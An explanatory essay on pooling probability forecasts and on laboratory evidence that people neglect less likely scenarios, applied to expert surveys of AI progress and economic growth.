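When calibrated forecasters give events a 10 percent chance, about 10 percent of those events happen. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that an average of calibrated forecasts is never itself calibrated if the forecasts differ and each has some weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too close to the middle.

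For example, suppose an accident happens if and only if two independent faults occur together, and each fault has a 10 percent chance. Two forecasters each check for a different fault. A forecaster who finds her fault puts the chance of an accident at 10 percent, which is correct given what she knows, and one who doesn't puts it at 0. If both say 10 percent, both faults are present and the accident is certain, but the average forecast is still 10 percent. If only one says 10 percent, the average is 5 percent even though the accident can't happen.

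When both faults are present, no combining rule can give the right answer if its result always stays between the lowest and highest forecasts. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* extends the criticism of the mean to medians and geometric means. Ranjan and Gneiting adjust the average with a curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, notes that the curve can be asymmetric, so it could correct small probabilities differently from large ones if there were enough data on both.

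Extremizing is a simpler correction. Baron and colleagues justify it with a case in which every forecaster gives an event a 60 percent chance, but for different reasons. Someone who knew all the reasons could be much more than 60 percent confident. Each forecaster sensibly holds back because she knows she is missing information, but the group as a whole is missing less. If they all had the same information, 60 percent would be the right group forecast and extremizing would make it worse.

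In their model, holding back multiplies a forecaster's log odds by a number c below 1, and extremizing with a = 1/c reverses this. They estimated a from a forecasting project in which 1,973 people answered questions about international politics, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For each question, they split the forecasters into halves by self-rated expertise. They then looked for the value of a that gave the lowest Brier score, a measure of squared error, on 80 questions with two possible answers.

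| Group and pooling rule | Best value of a | Brier score before extremizing | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

As the model predicts, the mean needs more extremizing than the median, because extremizing the mean must also correct the lopsided errors near the ends of the scale. The experts' forecasts need less extremizing than the others', presumably because the experts are missing less information. However, the other half did better than the experts after the correction. The scores somewhat overstate the improvement, since the researchers chose the amount of extremizing, *a*, using the same questions on which they measured it.

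Other work also supports moving pooled forecasts away from 50 percent. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a rule with one adjustable parameter on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. The rule was more accurate than several widely used alternatives. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) gives a theoretical reason. If forecasters have different amounts of information, a small move away from 50 percent is more likely to improve a pooled forecast than to harm it, though improvement is not guaranteed. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that choosing how far to move the forecast gives analysts an extra number to adjust until the results look good.

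### Why rare events may be different

The usual extremizing formula moves a forecast away from 50 percent. That makes sense if forecasters who knew nothing about an event would say 50 percent, but for a rare event they would start from a much lower base rate. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) gives the example of rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where forecasters may all agree that it rains on about 10 percent of days. If five of them forecast 10 percent for tomorrow, they may have no evidence beyond that base rate. In that case, extremizing their forecast towards zero would count the base rate five times as evidence for a dry day.

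A better version of the formula moves the forecast away from the shared base rate:

extremized odds = base odds × (pooled odds ÷ base odds)^a

When the base rate is 50 percent, the base odds are 1 and this is the ordinary rule. With a = 2, extremizing the geometric mean of the original five forecasts gives 0.011 percent at that base rate, 1.10 percent at a base rate of 1 percent, and about 10 percent at a base rate of 0.1 percent. In the last case, the pooled forecast of 1.05 percent is ten times the base rate, so the forecasters' evidence makes the disaster more likely than the base rate alone would, and extremizing should raise the forecast.

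The accident with two faults has the same structure. Its base rate is 1 percent, so two forecasts of 10 percent both indicate a higher risk than usual. Squaring the pooled odds in the ordinary way gives 1.2 percent. Starting from the base rate gives 55 percent, which is still too low but moves in the right direction.

There is no agreed base rate for an unprecedented event such as a catastrophe caused by AI. Using 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent changes the combined forecast by a factor of nine. Organisers who extremize in the ordinary way are in effect using a base rate of 50 percent, probably unintentionally.

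Accuracy studies can't settle the question with a few dozen ordinary events. If 80 independent events each have a 1 percent chance, there is a 45 percent chance that none of them happens. In that case, a forecaster who extremized every answer to 0.011 percent would look better than one who correctly said 1 percent. Squared error is also a poor guide for such small probabilities. When the true chance is 1 percent, a forecast of 0.011 percent raises the expected squared error by only about 0.0001, whereas the improvements in Baron and colleagues' table are between 0.016 and 0.057.

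Baron and colleagues are cautious about using one value of a everywhere. They expect questions to need less extremizing when they involve more irreducible uncertainty, which no available information could remove. In later research they found cases where the best a was below 1, which pulls the forecast back towards 50 percent, presumably because the original forecasts had been much too extreme. Such overconfidence would be especially harmful for a rare event, because a forecaster who says 0.1 percent when she should say 1 percent understates its probability tenfold.

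Two recent papers improve pooling but do not deal specifically with rare events. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combines forecasts from language models, using linear and log-odds pools whose coefficients come from past forecasts, so it works only where the outcomes of past forecasts are known. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* starts from a theorem that, in the worst case, combining many forecasts is only a constant factor better than picking one at random. It shows that organisers can do much better by asking forecasters further questions, though this takes more effort from everyone. Baron and colleagues, for instance, suggest asking how likely a forecaster would be to be correct if she had all the available information. The answers would be rough, but they would help to show whether a pooled forecast of 1 percent reflects separate evidence or a shared guess.

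### Averaging distributions of growth

For a quantity such as economic growth, each forecaster can give a probability distribution, and there are two natural ways to average these. Averaging probabilities means that, for each level of growth, we average the probabilities that forecasters give to growth at or below it. This method, called the linear pool, produces the same kind of mixture as a set of weighted scenarios. Averaging quantiles means that, for each percentile, such as the 90th, we average the levels of growth that forecasters give for it.

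Suppose one forecaster expects growth of 2 percent and another expects 10 percent, and each forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. The equally weighted linear pool has two peaks, near 2 and 10. By the law of total variance, its variance is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (10 − 2)² = 17, of which 16 comes from the gap between the two forecasts.

Averaging the quantiles gives a normal distribution with a single peak at 6 and a variance of 1. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) explains that quantile averaging preserves the curves' shape when they differ only in position and width.

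Both methods give a mean of 6 percent but very different probabilities. The chance of growth above 9 percent is 42 percent under the linear pool and 0.13 percent under quantile averaging. Quantile averaging also gives a 68 percent chance of growth between 5 and 7 percent, a range that both forecasters consider almost impossible.

Quantile averaging has done well on real economic data, despite this seemingly serious drawback. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that the two methods always have the same mean and that quantile averaging always has the lower variance. They then compared the methods on forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging was more accurate, whether the linear pool was too wide or too narrow.

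Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, reached the opposite conclusion using data from 49 studies, in which 530 experts had also answered 580 questions from their fields whose answers were known. He tested whether those answers fell within the combined ranges as often as they should have. At the 5 percent level, quantile averaging failed this test in 28 studies, and the equally weighted linear pool failed in two. Cooke advocates his own method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on such questions, but that doesn't explain the result, because his method failed in three studies, one more than the equally weighted linear pool.

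The quality of the individual forecasts may explain much of the disagreement. Only 26 percent of Cooke's experts would have passed the accuracy test individually. Quantile averaging roughly preserves the average width of the experts' ranges, however far apart those ranges are, so if the experts are overconfident, the combined forecast will be too. The linear pool becomes wider when experts disagree, which helps if they are overconfident but hurts if their own ranges were already wide enough. For this reason, *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a family of methods between the two.

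Professional forecasts of next year's growth usually lie close together, so the choice of method has a modest effect on the tails. Long-range forecasts of growth under advanced AI can be much further apart. If four forecasters expected 2 percent growth and a fifth expected 10 percent, again with standard deviations of 1 point, the linear pool would give a 17 percent chance of growth above 9 percent. Quantile averaging would give a chance of about one in 30 million.

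## Laboratory experiments on predicting from uncertain possibilities

Pooling rules combine forecasts that people have already made. Psychologists have studied an earlier step, in which one person has to make a prediction that depends on which of several uncertain possibilities is true. The experiments mostly use mundane possibilities, such as which child drew a picture or which snails live in a lake. But the task has the same structure as a downstream forecast, and the experimenters can compare the answers with what the law of total probability requires.

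### Predicting from the likeliest category

Schum (1973), introducing a set of papers on chains of inference, describes each event in a chain as a link between what someone can observe and the hypothesis she wants to judge. In the same journal issue, *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) examines the idea that people settle on their best guess at one stage and then treat it as certain at the next, which amounts to reasoning from a single scenario.

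*Predictions from Uncertain Categorizations* (Murphy and Ross, 1994) tested whether people consider less likely possibilities when they make predictions. Participants saw coloured shapes that several children had supposedly drawn, including five triangles, three of them by a child called Bob. Asked about a new triangle, almost everyone judged that Bob had probably drawn it, with about 60 percent confidence. According to *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015), they then predicted its colour from Bob's drawings alone. Changing the less likely children's drawings did not affect the predictions. *Category-based predictions* (Ross and Murphy, 1996) found the same with short stories about an object of uncertain identity, even when the stories emphasised the uncertainty.

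In these experiments, researchers inferred neglect when averages did not differ, so they could have missed a minority of participants who used every category. *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction* (Murphy and Ross, 2010) introduced a design in which each answer shows how the person reached it. In a display of this type, Federico has drawn seven squares, four striped and three black, and Cyrus has drawn four, all black. Participants say who most likely drew a new square, how likely that is, and what pattern the square has.

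Federico is the likelier artist, at 7/11 or 64 percent, and someone who thinks only of him will predict stripes. But the chance that the square is black is

7/11 × 3/7 + 4/11 × 1 = 7/11,

which is also 64 percent, so black is the better prediction. Participants chose the answer that uses both children only 30 percent of the time. Of 47 people, 22 consistently predicted from the likeliest child and 7 consistently used both. Yet they rated the likeliest child at only about 65 percent, so they knew that somebody else could have drawn the square.

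Even the 30 percent figure is probably too high. In *Reasoning with uncertain categories* (2012), Murphy, Chen and Ross ran a control in which the second child's drawings gave no reason to prefer the minority pattern. People still chose it 12 percent of the time, presumably because they had miscounted or weren't paying attention, compared with 35 percent in the standard version. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people really combine the categories in about a quarter of responses in such tasks.

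### When people use more than one category

Murphy and Ross asked people to write down a probability for every child, with a total of 100 percent, before predicting the colour. With this step, 87 percent of answers were correct, compared with 30 percent in a separate experiment without it. Murphy and colleagues then repeated the comparison within one experiment, randomly assigning 48 people to the two procedures, and the share of correct answers rose from 34 to 69 percent. Both groups gave the most likely child almost the same probability, 70 and 68 percent, so the written list mainly changed how people used their beliefs about the artist and had little effect on the beliefs themselves.

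Reading the probabilities did not have this effect. When Murphy and colleagues told participants that a figure was, for example, 67 percent likely to be Jordan's and 33 percent likely to be Adam's, 32 percent of answers used both children, compared with 47 percent in the standard version. With only 15 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance, and the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. But a pilot study with another 30 people found no benefit either, with rates of 39 and 40 percent.

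Participants in another experiment often considered only one child even when both were equally likely to have drawn the new figure. They knew the chances were equal, since their average rating for the child they picked was 50.5 percent. Only 48 percent of their predictions used both children, almost the same as the 47 percent when one child was clearly more likely. For the rest, they picked a child more or less arbitrarily and predicted from that child's drawings. When the experimenters placed one child's drawings above the other's, 14 of the 16 participants favoured the top one.

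Drawing attention to the less likely category can make people neglect the likelier one instead. Murphy and colleagues asked people how likely it was that one named child had drawn a figure, and told them that the choice of name carried no information. When the question named the likelier child, 55 percent of predictions followed that child's favourite shape. When it named the less likely child, 57 percent followed that child's favourite shape and only 2 percent followed the likelier child's. The share of predictions that combined information about both children rose only from 35 to 42 percent, which could be chance.

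Some of the questions named a child who couldn't have drawn the figure. Participants gave this child an average probability of 2 percent, but 54 percent of the predictions that followed were based on that child's drawings. Half of the 20 participants always relied on the child named in the question over the one they thought more likely, eight never did, and two sometimes did. Someone who has just read a report about a single unlikely AI scenario might similarly rely on it too much for a while instead of ignoring it.

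Murphy and colleagues think writing down a category's probability keeps the category in working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. They doubt that writing it down reminds people of a principle they already know. In their last experiment, they showed 20 people written arguments for different answers. People chose the argument that considered only the most likely child 45 percent of the time, and the one that combined both children 35 percent of the time.

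Other researchers have found much less neglect. In an experiment by Papadopoulos, Hayes and Newell (2011), 98 percent of predictions fitted a strategy of counting matching objects across the whole display, regardless of category. Counting gives the right answer about the square, because the display has seven black squares and four striped ones. Murphy and colleagues note that this experiment used two categories instead of four, and Australian instead of American students, but they can't say which difference matters. Counting also requires examples, and AI forecasters have no set of past worlds with slow, moderate and rapid progress to count.

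Hayes and Newell (2009) found that people used several categories more often when they weren't first asked which one was most likely. People are also more likely to consider several categories when some are dangerous, according to work by Zhu and Murphy (2013) that Johnson and Hill (2017) describe in *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*. People might therefore neglect catastrophic AI scenarios less than dull ones. Zhao and Osherson (2010) found that in some settings, when people state all the component probabilities, their estimates can come close to following the law of total probability.

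Researchers also disagree about the mental process behind these predictions. Nosofsky (2015), in *An Exemplar-Model Account of Feature Inference from Uncertain Categorizations*, proposes that a person compares the new object with remembered examples and treats the category she has inferred as one more feature to compare. On this account, Federico's drawings count for more once she has named him, but the other drawings can still affect her prediction. *Predictions with Uncertain Categorization* offers a Bayesian model for continuous features, which are more like growth rates than stripes are, and reports that the results of two experiments matched the model's qualitative predictions. Neglect of less likely categories is therefore common, but not universal or always complete.

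### Belief digitization

The drawing experiments don't show whether the problem occurs only with categories. *Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) reports eight studies in which people treated one of two explanations as true when they used it to predict something else, even though they said the other might be right. The researchers call this digitization because people treat a belief they hold with 65 percent confidence as a one or a zero in the next step. The details below come from the researchers' 2015 paper, which presented some of these results earlier.

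In one experiment, researchers told 120 people recruited online about a lake that had lost its sculpin fish and its crayfish. Either one species of snail had caused both losses, or two other species had each caused one. The 72 participants who consistently rated the single-species explanation at least as likely as the other gave it an average probability of 66 percent, leaving 34 percent for the two-species explanation. Participants then estimated the chance that the lake also had a proliferation of bacteria. Depending on the version of the story, a proliferation was either "usual" or "occasional" under each explanation.

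Bacteria that are common under the less likely explanation should raise the estimate, but by less than if they were common under the more likely one. The table gives the average estimates from this experiment and three variations, with 72 to 91 people in each. The second row comes from Johnson (2017), *Cognition as Sense-Making*, a doctoral dissertation on the same line of research.

| How participants learned the probabilities | Bacteria occasional under both explanations | Usual only under the likelier one | Usual only under the less likely one |
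|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the explanations themselves | 60.2% | 70.6% | 59.3% |
| Read how often each cause occurs in such lakes | 54.0% | 66.6% | 55.9% |
| Read that this lake had a 65% and a 35% chance | 66.0% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| As above, with "occasionally" as 20% and "usually" as 80% | 34.3% | 64.8% | 48.0% |

The first row is weaker evidence of total neglect than it may look. Making bacteria usual under the more likely explanation raised the estimate by about 10 points. An explanation with roughly half that weight should have raised it by about 5, but the estimate fell by 1. Individual answers varied widely, though, with a standard deviation of about 23 points, so a shortfall of 6 is hard to tell from noise. Johnson and colleagues report that the data are about ten times as likely if the less likely explanation had no effect as if it had one. But their comparison allows for large effects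 as well as small ones, which favors "no effect" whenever the effect is small. When they compared each person's estimates with what that person's own probabilities implied, the data were only 1.4 times as likely if a shortfall existed as if it didn't.

The third row is more convincing because, by the same test, the data are almost 800 times more likely if people underused the 35 percent explanation than if they did not. As with the drawings, reading a probability did not lead people to use it.

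In the last row, people did use both explanations. Applying the law of total probability to the numbers in the question gives 20, 59 and 41 percent. Participants' estimates were all too high, and making bacteria usual under the less likely explanation raised them by 14 points instead of 21. But doing the same under the likelier explanation also raised them by too little, 30 points instead of 39. The less likely explanation therefore had about 31 percent of the combined effect, close to its weight of 35 percent. The researchers' test on the larger group of 113 participants still found an average shortfall of 5 points.

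Johnson and colleagues suggest that complete numbers let people treat the task as arithmetic. Johnson's dissertation suggests that the size of the difference may also have caught participants' attention, since the gap between 20 and 80 percent is far larger than the one they seem to have inferred from "occasionally" and "usually". The experiments don't separate these two possibilities. The 2020 paper traces digitization to a bottleneck in simulating hypothetical worlds, because using a second explanation requires a person to imagine a second lake and work out what would happen there. If this is right, people should be especially prone to neglect detailed AI scenarios, since each one takes a lot of imagining.

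Johnson and Hill used a task closer to economic forecasting. Participants read about a government that seemed likely to raise public spending but might cut it, and then estimated the chance that the US stock market would rise. They gave the likelier policy a probability of 83 percent on average. When a market rise was unlikely under both policies, they estimated its chance at 28.8 percent. When it was likely only under the less likely policy, they estimated 30.3 percent, although their other answers implied 37.6 percent.

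In a second version, participants read that the two policies had chances of 70 and 30 percent, and predicted the value of a market index in three months. Making a rise likely under the 30 percent policy changed the average prediction by only 0.04 percentage points. If participants were reporting an expected value, it should have changed by about 1.4 points. But a person who thinks they are supposed to give the most likely value can reasonably ignore the 30 percent policy. Similarly, a coherent forecaster's median can stay the same when she drops an unlikely scenario.

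Johnson and Hill reply that everyone would have had to read the question this way, since the average should have risen by about 0.7 points if even half of them had reported an expected value. That is fair, but the answers varied so much that a rise of this size could have gone undetected. The first version doesn't have this problem, because a probability has to take both policies into account however likely they are.

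In a pooled sample of 266, people who reported more investing experience or knowledge were no better at using the less likely policy in their predictions. Both correlations were within 0.02 of zero. The participants were mostly amateurs rating themselves, so this is weak evidence about professional economists.

### How a list of possibilities changes their weights

The experiments so far test how people use probabilities they already have. The weight people give each possibility also depends on how the possibilities are listed.

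A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used trees with four to eight branches to show why a car might fail to start. Suppose someone who sees a full tree attributes 20 percent of failures to the ignition, 25 percent to the fuel system and 5 percent to "all other problems". If the experimenters remove the ignition and fuel branches, her figure for other problems should rise to 50 percent. But *Fault Trees* reports that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. In this example, most of the missing 45 points would go to the branches still on the page. A catch-all such as "some other course of AI progress" could receive too little weight for the same reason.

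People judged a branch more important when it was split in two, but adding detail to the branches had only small effects. This suggests that in a set of scenarios, the number of entries for a possibility could matter more than the length of its description.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed an explanation that covers both omission and splitting. They attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has some support, s, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A, when B is the alternative, is

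P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

If "rapid AI progress" has a support of 10 and "anything else" has 90, the judged probability is 10 percent. If the same outcome is instead described as "rapid progress through automated research, new algorithms or faster chips", and the three parts have supports of 6, 5 and 4, the total is 15 and the judged probability rises to 15 ÷ 105, or about 14 percent. In the theory, unpacking a description like this can increase its support but not reduce it, because it reminds people of cases they had overlooked, while they get no reminder of the causes still grouped under "all other problems".

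In Murphy and colleagues' experiment with named children, participants gave an average probability of 80.8 percent when asked about the likelier child and 54.4 percent when asked about the less likely one. These add up to 135.2 percent, although the two alternatives should total 100. Each participant answered the two questions about different pairs of children, so no one contradicted herself directly. Each question named one child and did not draw attention to the others. The average total was 151 percent among the people who always predicted from whichever child the question named, but only 110 percent among those who never did so in the trials with an impossible child. The people who most inflated a possibility when a question named it were therefore also the most likely to overlook the alternatives when predicting.

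Requiring the probabilities to add up to 100 percent removes the excess, but the way the possibilities are listed can still distort their relative sizes. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose that people start by giving every listed category an equal probability and then adjust too little towards what they believe. The probabilities then depend on how someone has divided up the possibilities, a bias called partition dependence. In their five studies, people who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible.

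Take the forecaster who believes that slow, moderate and rapid progress have probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent, and suppose that she adjusts only halfway from equal weights. If an outcome has a true weight of p in her mind and takes up k of the n categories on the list, she will report

½ × p + ½ × k/n.

With three categories, the equal share is 33.3 percent, so she reports 41.7 percent for slow progress, 36.7 percent for moderate and 21.7 percent for rapid. With six categories, the equal share is 16.7 percent, and her answers depend on which scenarios the organisers split. If they split rapid progress into four versions that she thinks each have a 2.5 percent chance, she reports 9.6 percent for each, or 38.3 percent in total. If they instead split slow progress into three equally likely versions and moderate progress into two, she reports 13.3 percent for rapid progress.

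The table also gives her forecast of high unemployment, assuming that its chance remains 2 percent under slow progress, 5 percent under moderate progress and 60 percent under rapid progress.

| Categories on the list | Weight on rapid progress | Implied chance of high unemployment | Forecast from the likeliest category alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual beliefs | 10% | 9.0% | 2% |
| Slow, moderate, rapid | 21.7% | 15.7% | 2% |
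| Slow, moderate, four versions of rapid | 38.3% | 25.1% | 2% |
| Three versions of slow, two of moderate, rapid | 13.3% | 10.8% | 5% |

In the third row, the list almost quadruples the weight on rapid progress. If the forecaster then reasons only from the most likely category, which is still slow progress, her unemployment forecast is 2 percent, less than a quarter of what her actual beliefs imply. She then gives rapid progress too much weight in her scenario probabilities but ignores it in her forecast, and the two errors do not cancel because they affect different answers.

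The halfway figure is arbitrary, and shifting towards equal weights isn't always a mistake. Someone who knows little about AI could reasonably infer from the list that its writers consider every entry worth attention. But the list is misleading in this respect if they included an entry because it was extreme or for variety.

Dividing a continuous quantity into named categories can also hide differences within each category. Fisher and Keil (2018), in *The Binary Bias*, found that people who summarise evidence tend to sort it into discrete groups and compare the groups, without properly weighing how extreme each piece is. A forecaster who did this with economists' reports might count predictions of 4 percent and 20 percent growth equally as "fast growth".

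### How a story changes the weights

Scenarios usually come with a story, and a plausible story can make its ending seem more likely. Under the conjunction rule, two events together can't be more likely than either alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people readily break this rule. In their best-known example, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

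Critics have objected that some participants may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case their answer isn't a fallacy. That reading is less plausible when different people judge the two statements. Tversky and Kahneman ran such a test with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although any future with both events also includes the suspension. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension that they might not have thought of themselves.

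An AI scenario works in a similar way when its writers explain how rapid progress would come about, for example through systems that automate AI research. A reader who had not thought of any route to rapid progress may be right to raise her probability of it, since she has learned something. But every added step makes the particular story less likely, and she is making a mistake if she gives that story a higher probability than rapid progress overall.

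Imagining an outcome can have a similar effect even without new information. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked people before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Carroll attributed the difference to availability, the tendency to judge an event's likelihood by how easily it comes to mind. Each person imagined only one result, so the experiment did not test the effect of imagining both with equal care, which is closer to what readers of a balanced set of scenarios are meant to do.

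Reading several scenarios can also affect how sure people feel. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, distinguished a forecaster's confidence in her forecast from the uncertainty she expresses about the outcome, and found that presenting scenarios affected the two differently. Participants in a scenario workshop may therefore feel better informed without having narrowed the range of outcomes they consider possible, and a wide range does not mean that the workshop confused them.

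A story may make an unlikely future seem more probable without changing predictions that depend on which future occurs. If a vivid account of rapid progress moves a reader's probability from 10 to 25 percent, slow or moderate progress is still more likely, and she may base her prediction on that alone. Johnson and Hill point out that a narrative follows a single sequence of events instead of a web of possibilities. The story a forecaster has in mind when she makes her prediction may therefore affect it more than the probabilities she assigned to the different scenarios earlier.

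### What carries over to expert AI forecasts

Unlike a survey of experts, a laboratory experiment lets researchers change one thing, such as whether people write down every probability, and assign participants to the versions at random. In the drawing tasks, researchers also know the right answer. The results show that people can state a probability of a third and then fail to use it. An expert who publishes a 14 percent probability of rapid AI progress may therefore not have used that probability in her growth forecast.

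It is harder to say whether experts neglect a 14 percent scenario. The neglected possibilities in these experiments mostly had probabilities of 30 to 40 percent, which made neglect easier to detect. If the less likely explanation in the first snail experiment had a weight of 14 percent, it should have raised the estimates by less than 2 points, too little for a study of that size to detect. People may neglect a less likely scenario even more, or they may give it extra attention because it is dramatic, as the work on dangerous categories suggests.

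The participants were mostly students and online workers who spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar problem, whereas AI researchers and economists know their subject, may have thought about it for years, and can use a spreadsheet. Fox and Clemen's results suggest that knowledge reduces the effect of a list's wording but does not eliminate it. Tversky and Kahneman's professional forecasters still gave the more detailed future a higher probability. Neither study tested whether experts combine several scenarios when making a forecast that depends on which one occurs.

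The way organisers collect a forecast probably matters too. A survey that requires a weight for every scenario and a number for each conditional forecast resembles the laboratory conditions in which people did best. A policymaker who reads five scenarios without probabilities, then plans for the one that seems most likely, is working in conditions closer to those in which people did worst. But survey respondents have to produce the conditional numbers themselves, while the participants who managed to combine the snail explanations were shown those numbers.

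None of these experiments can determine the correct weight for a future that has never happened. Anyone can count the squares in a display and find that Cyrus drew four out of eleven, but an AI scenario has no such count. If an expert gives rapid AI progress 22 percent on a list of three scenarios, we can't tell from her answer whether she believes that figure or believes 10 percent and has moved halfway towards giving each scenario an equal share.

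## A survey that asked for both scenario weights and economic forecasts

Testing whether experts use their own probabilities requires three kinds of answer from the same person: a weight for each scenario, a forecast for each scenario and an overall forecast. Karger and colleagues collected all three for the US economy. Their survey comes closest to testing whether experts show the neglect that psychologists found in the laboratory. It is a weak test, mainly because most respondents think that even rapid AI progress would change economic growth by only a percentage point or two.

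### Who answered, and what they forecast

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The researchers contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, of whom 147, or 3 percent, finished it. After removing people who did not meet their criteria, they kept 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. Most results combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts". The survey also included 38 superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the US public. The economists who answered were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers.

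Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey, compared with a few minutes for a laboratory task. They also wrote explanations of their forecasts, and the researchers offered prizes for the best ones.

The three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, regardless of how widely people use it. An ability counts only if AI costs no more than a person and is as reliable. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days.

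The table gives each group's average weights and its median forecasts of annual GDP growth from 2025 to 2029.

| Group | Weight on slow, moderate, rapid (%) | Growth if slow, moderate, rapid (%) | Overall growth forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6, 47.4, 14.0 | 2.0, 2.6, 3.3 | 2.5 |
| AI experts | 38.1, 45.9, 16.1 | 2.3, 3.0, 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Superforecasters | 45.0, 42.4, 12.6 | 2.2, 2.6, 3.7 | 2.5 |
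| General public | 40.8, 41.0, 18.1 | 2.0, 2.7, 3.5 | 2.4 |

### Testing the economists' forecasts for lost weight

The economists' average weights and median forecasts imply overall growth of

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47 percent.

If they had left out the rapid progress scenario and rescaled the other two weights, the result would have been 2.33 percent. If they had all reasoned from the moderate scenario alone, it would have been 2.6 percent. Their actual median was 2.5 percent, which is closest to the result of weighting all three scenarios but also close to the moderate scenario.

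These differences are too small to tell the possibilities apart. Karger and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.8 percent for the economists' overall median, which includes all three figures. Many respondents also seem to have given round numbers, and someone who rounds to the nearest half a percentage point would answer 2.5 in each case.

The forecast shows that the economists did not simply assume slow progress, which would have given 2.0 percent. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts that the researchers used for comparison are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, so the economists seem to have added something for AI.

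Outcomes that differ more between scenarios are a better test. The next table applies the same arithmetic to more of the economists' median forecasts. The moderate column also shows what the median forecasts would have been if all the economists had considered only the moderate scenario.

| Economists' forecast (%) | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Implied by all three | Implied without rapid | Overall forecast given |
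|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households, 2050 | 73.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 74.1 | 75.0 |
| Workers' share of economic output, 2050 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 50.1 | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 55.0 | 57.6 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Share of electricity used by AI, 2050 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
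| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0 | 12.9 | 24.2 | 12.6 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2050 | 25.0 | 44.7 | 62.0 | 39.5 | 35.9 | 40.0 |

The last two rows have the widest gaps between scenarios, but they suggest opposite conclusions. The economists' overall forecast of assisted work hours for 2050 is almost exactly what full weighting implies, and far from both alternatives. Their forecast for 2030 is lower than all three figures, as if they had ignored the rapid-progress scenario and some of the weight they gave the moderate one.

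Part of the shortfall for 2030 may be legitimate, because a coherent overall median can be lower than the weighted average of the scenario medians. But the forecast for electricity use in 2050 has a similar shape and shows no shortfall. Economists are unlikely to have considered the weight they gave to rapid progress when forecasting one outcome and forgotten it for another, so the group medians are probably a poor guide to how individuals reasoned.

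### The other groups

The AI experts look more like people who have lost weight somewhere. For 2045 to 2049, their median growth forecasts were 2.6 percent after slow progress, 4.0 after moderate and 5.3 after rapid. They gave slow progress an average weight of 38.1 percent. Even if all the remaining weight went to the moderate scenario, the overall forecast should be at least

0.381 × 2.6 + 0.619 × 4.0 = 3.47 percent,

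and any weight on rapid progress would raise it further. Their overall median was 3.0 percent. To get that figure from these conditional forecasts, they would have needed to give slow progress a weight of at least 71 percent.

The same thing happens with wealth. The AI experts expected the richest tenth of households to hold 74.0 percent of it in 2050 after slow AI progress and 77.0 percent after moderate progress. By the same reasoning, their overall forecast should have been at least 75.9 percent, but it was 75.0 percent.

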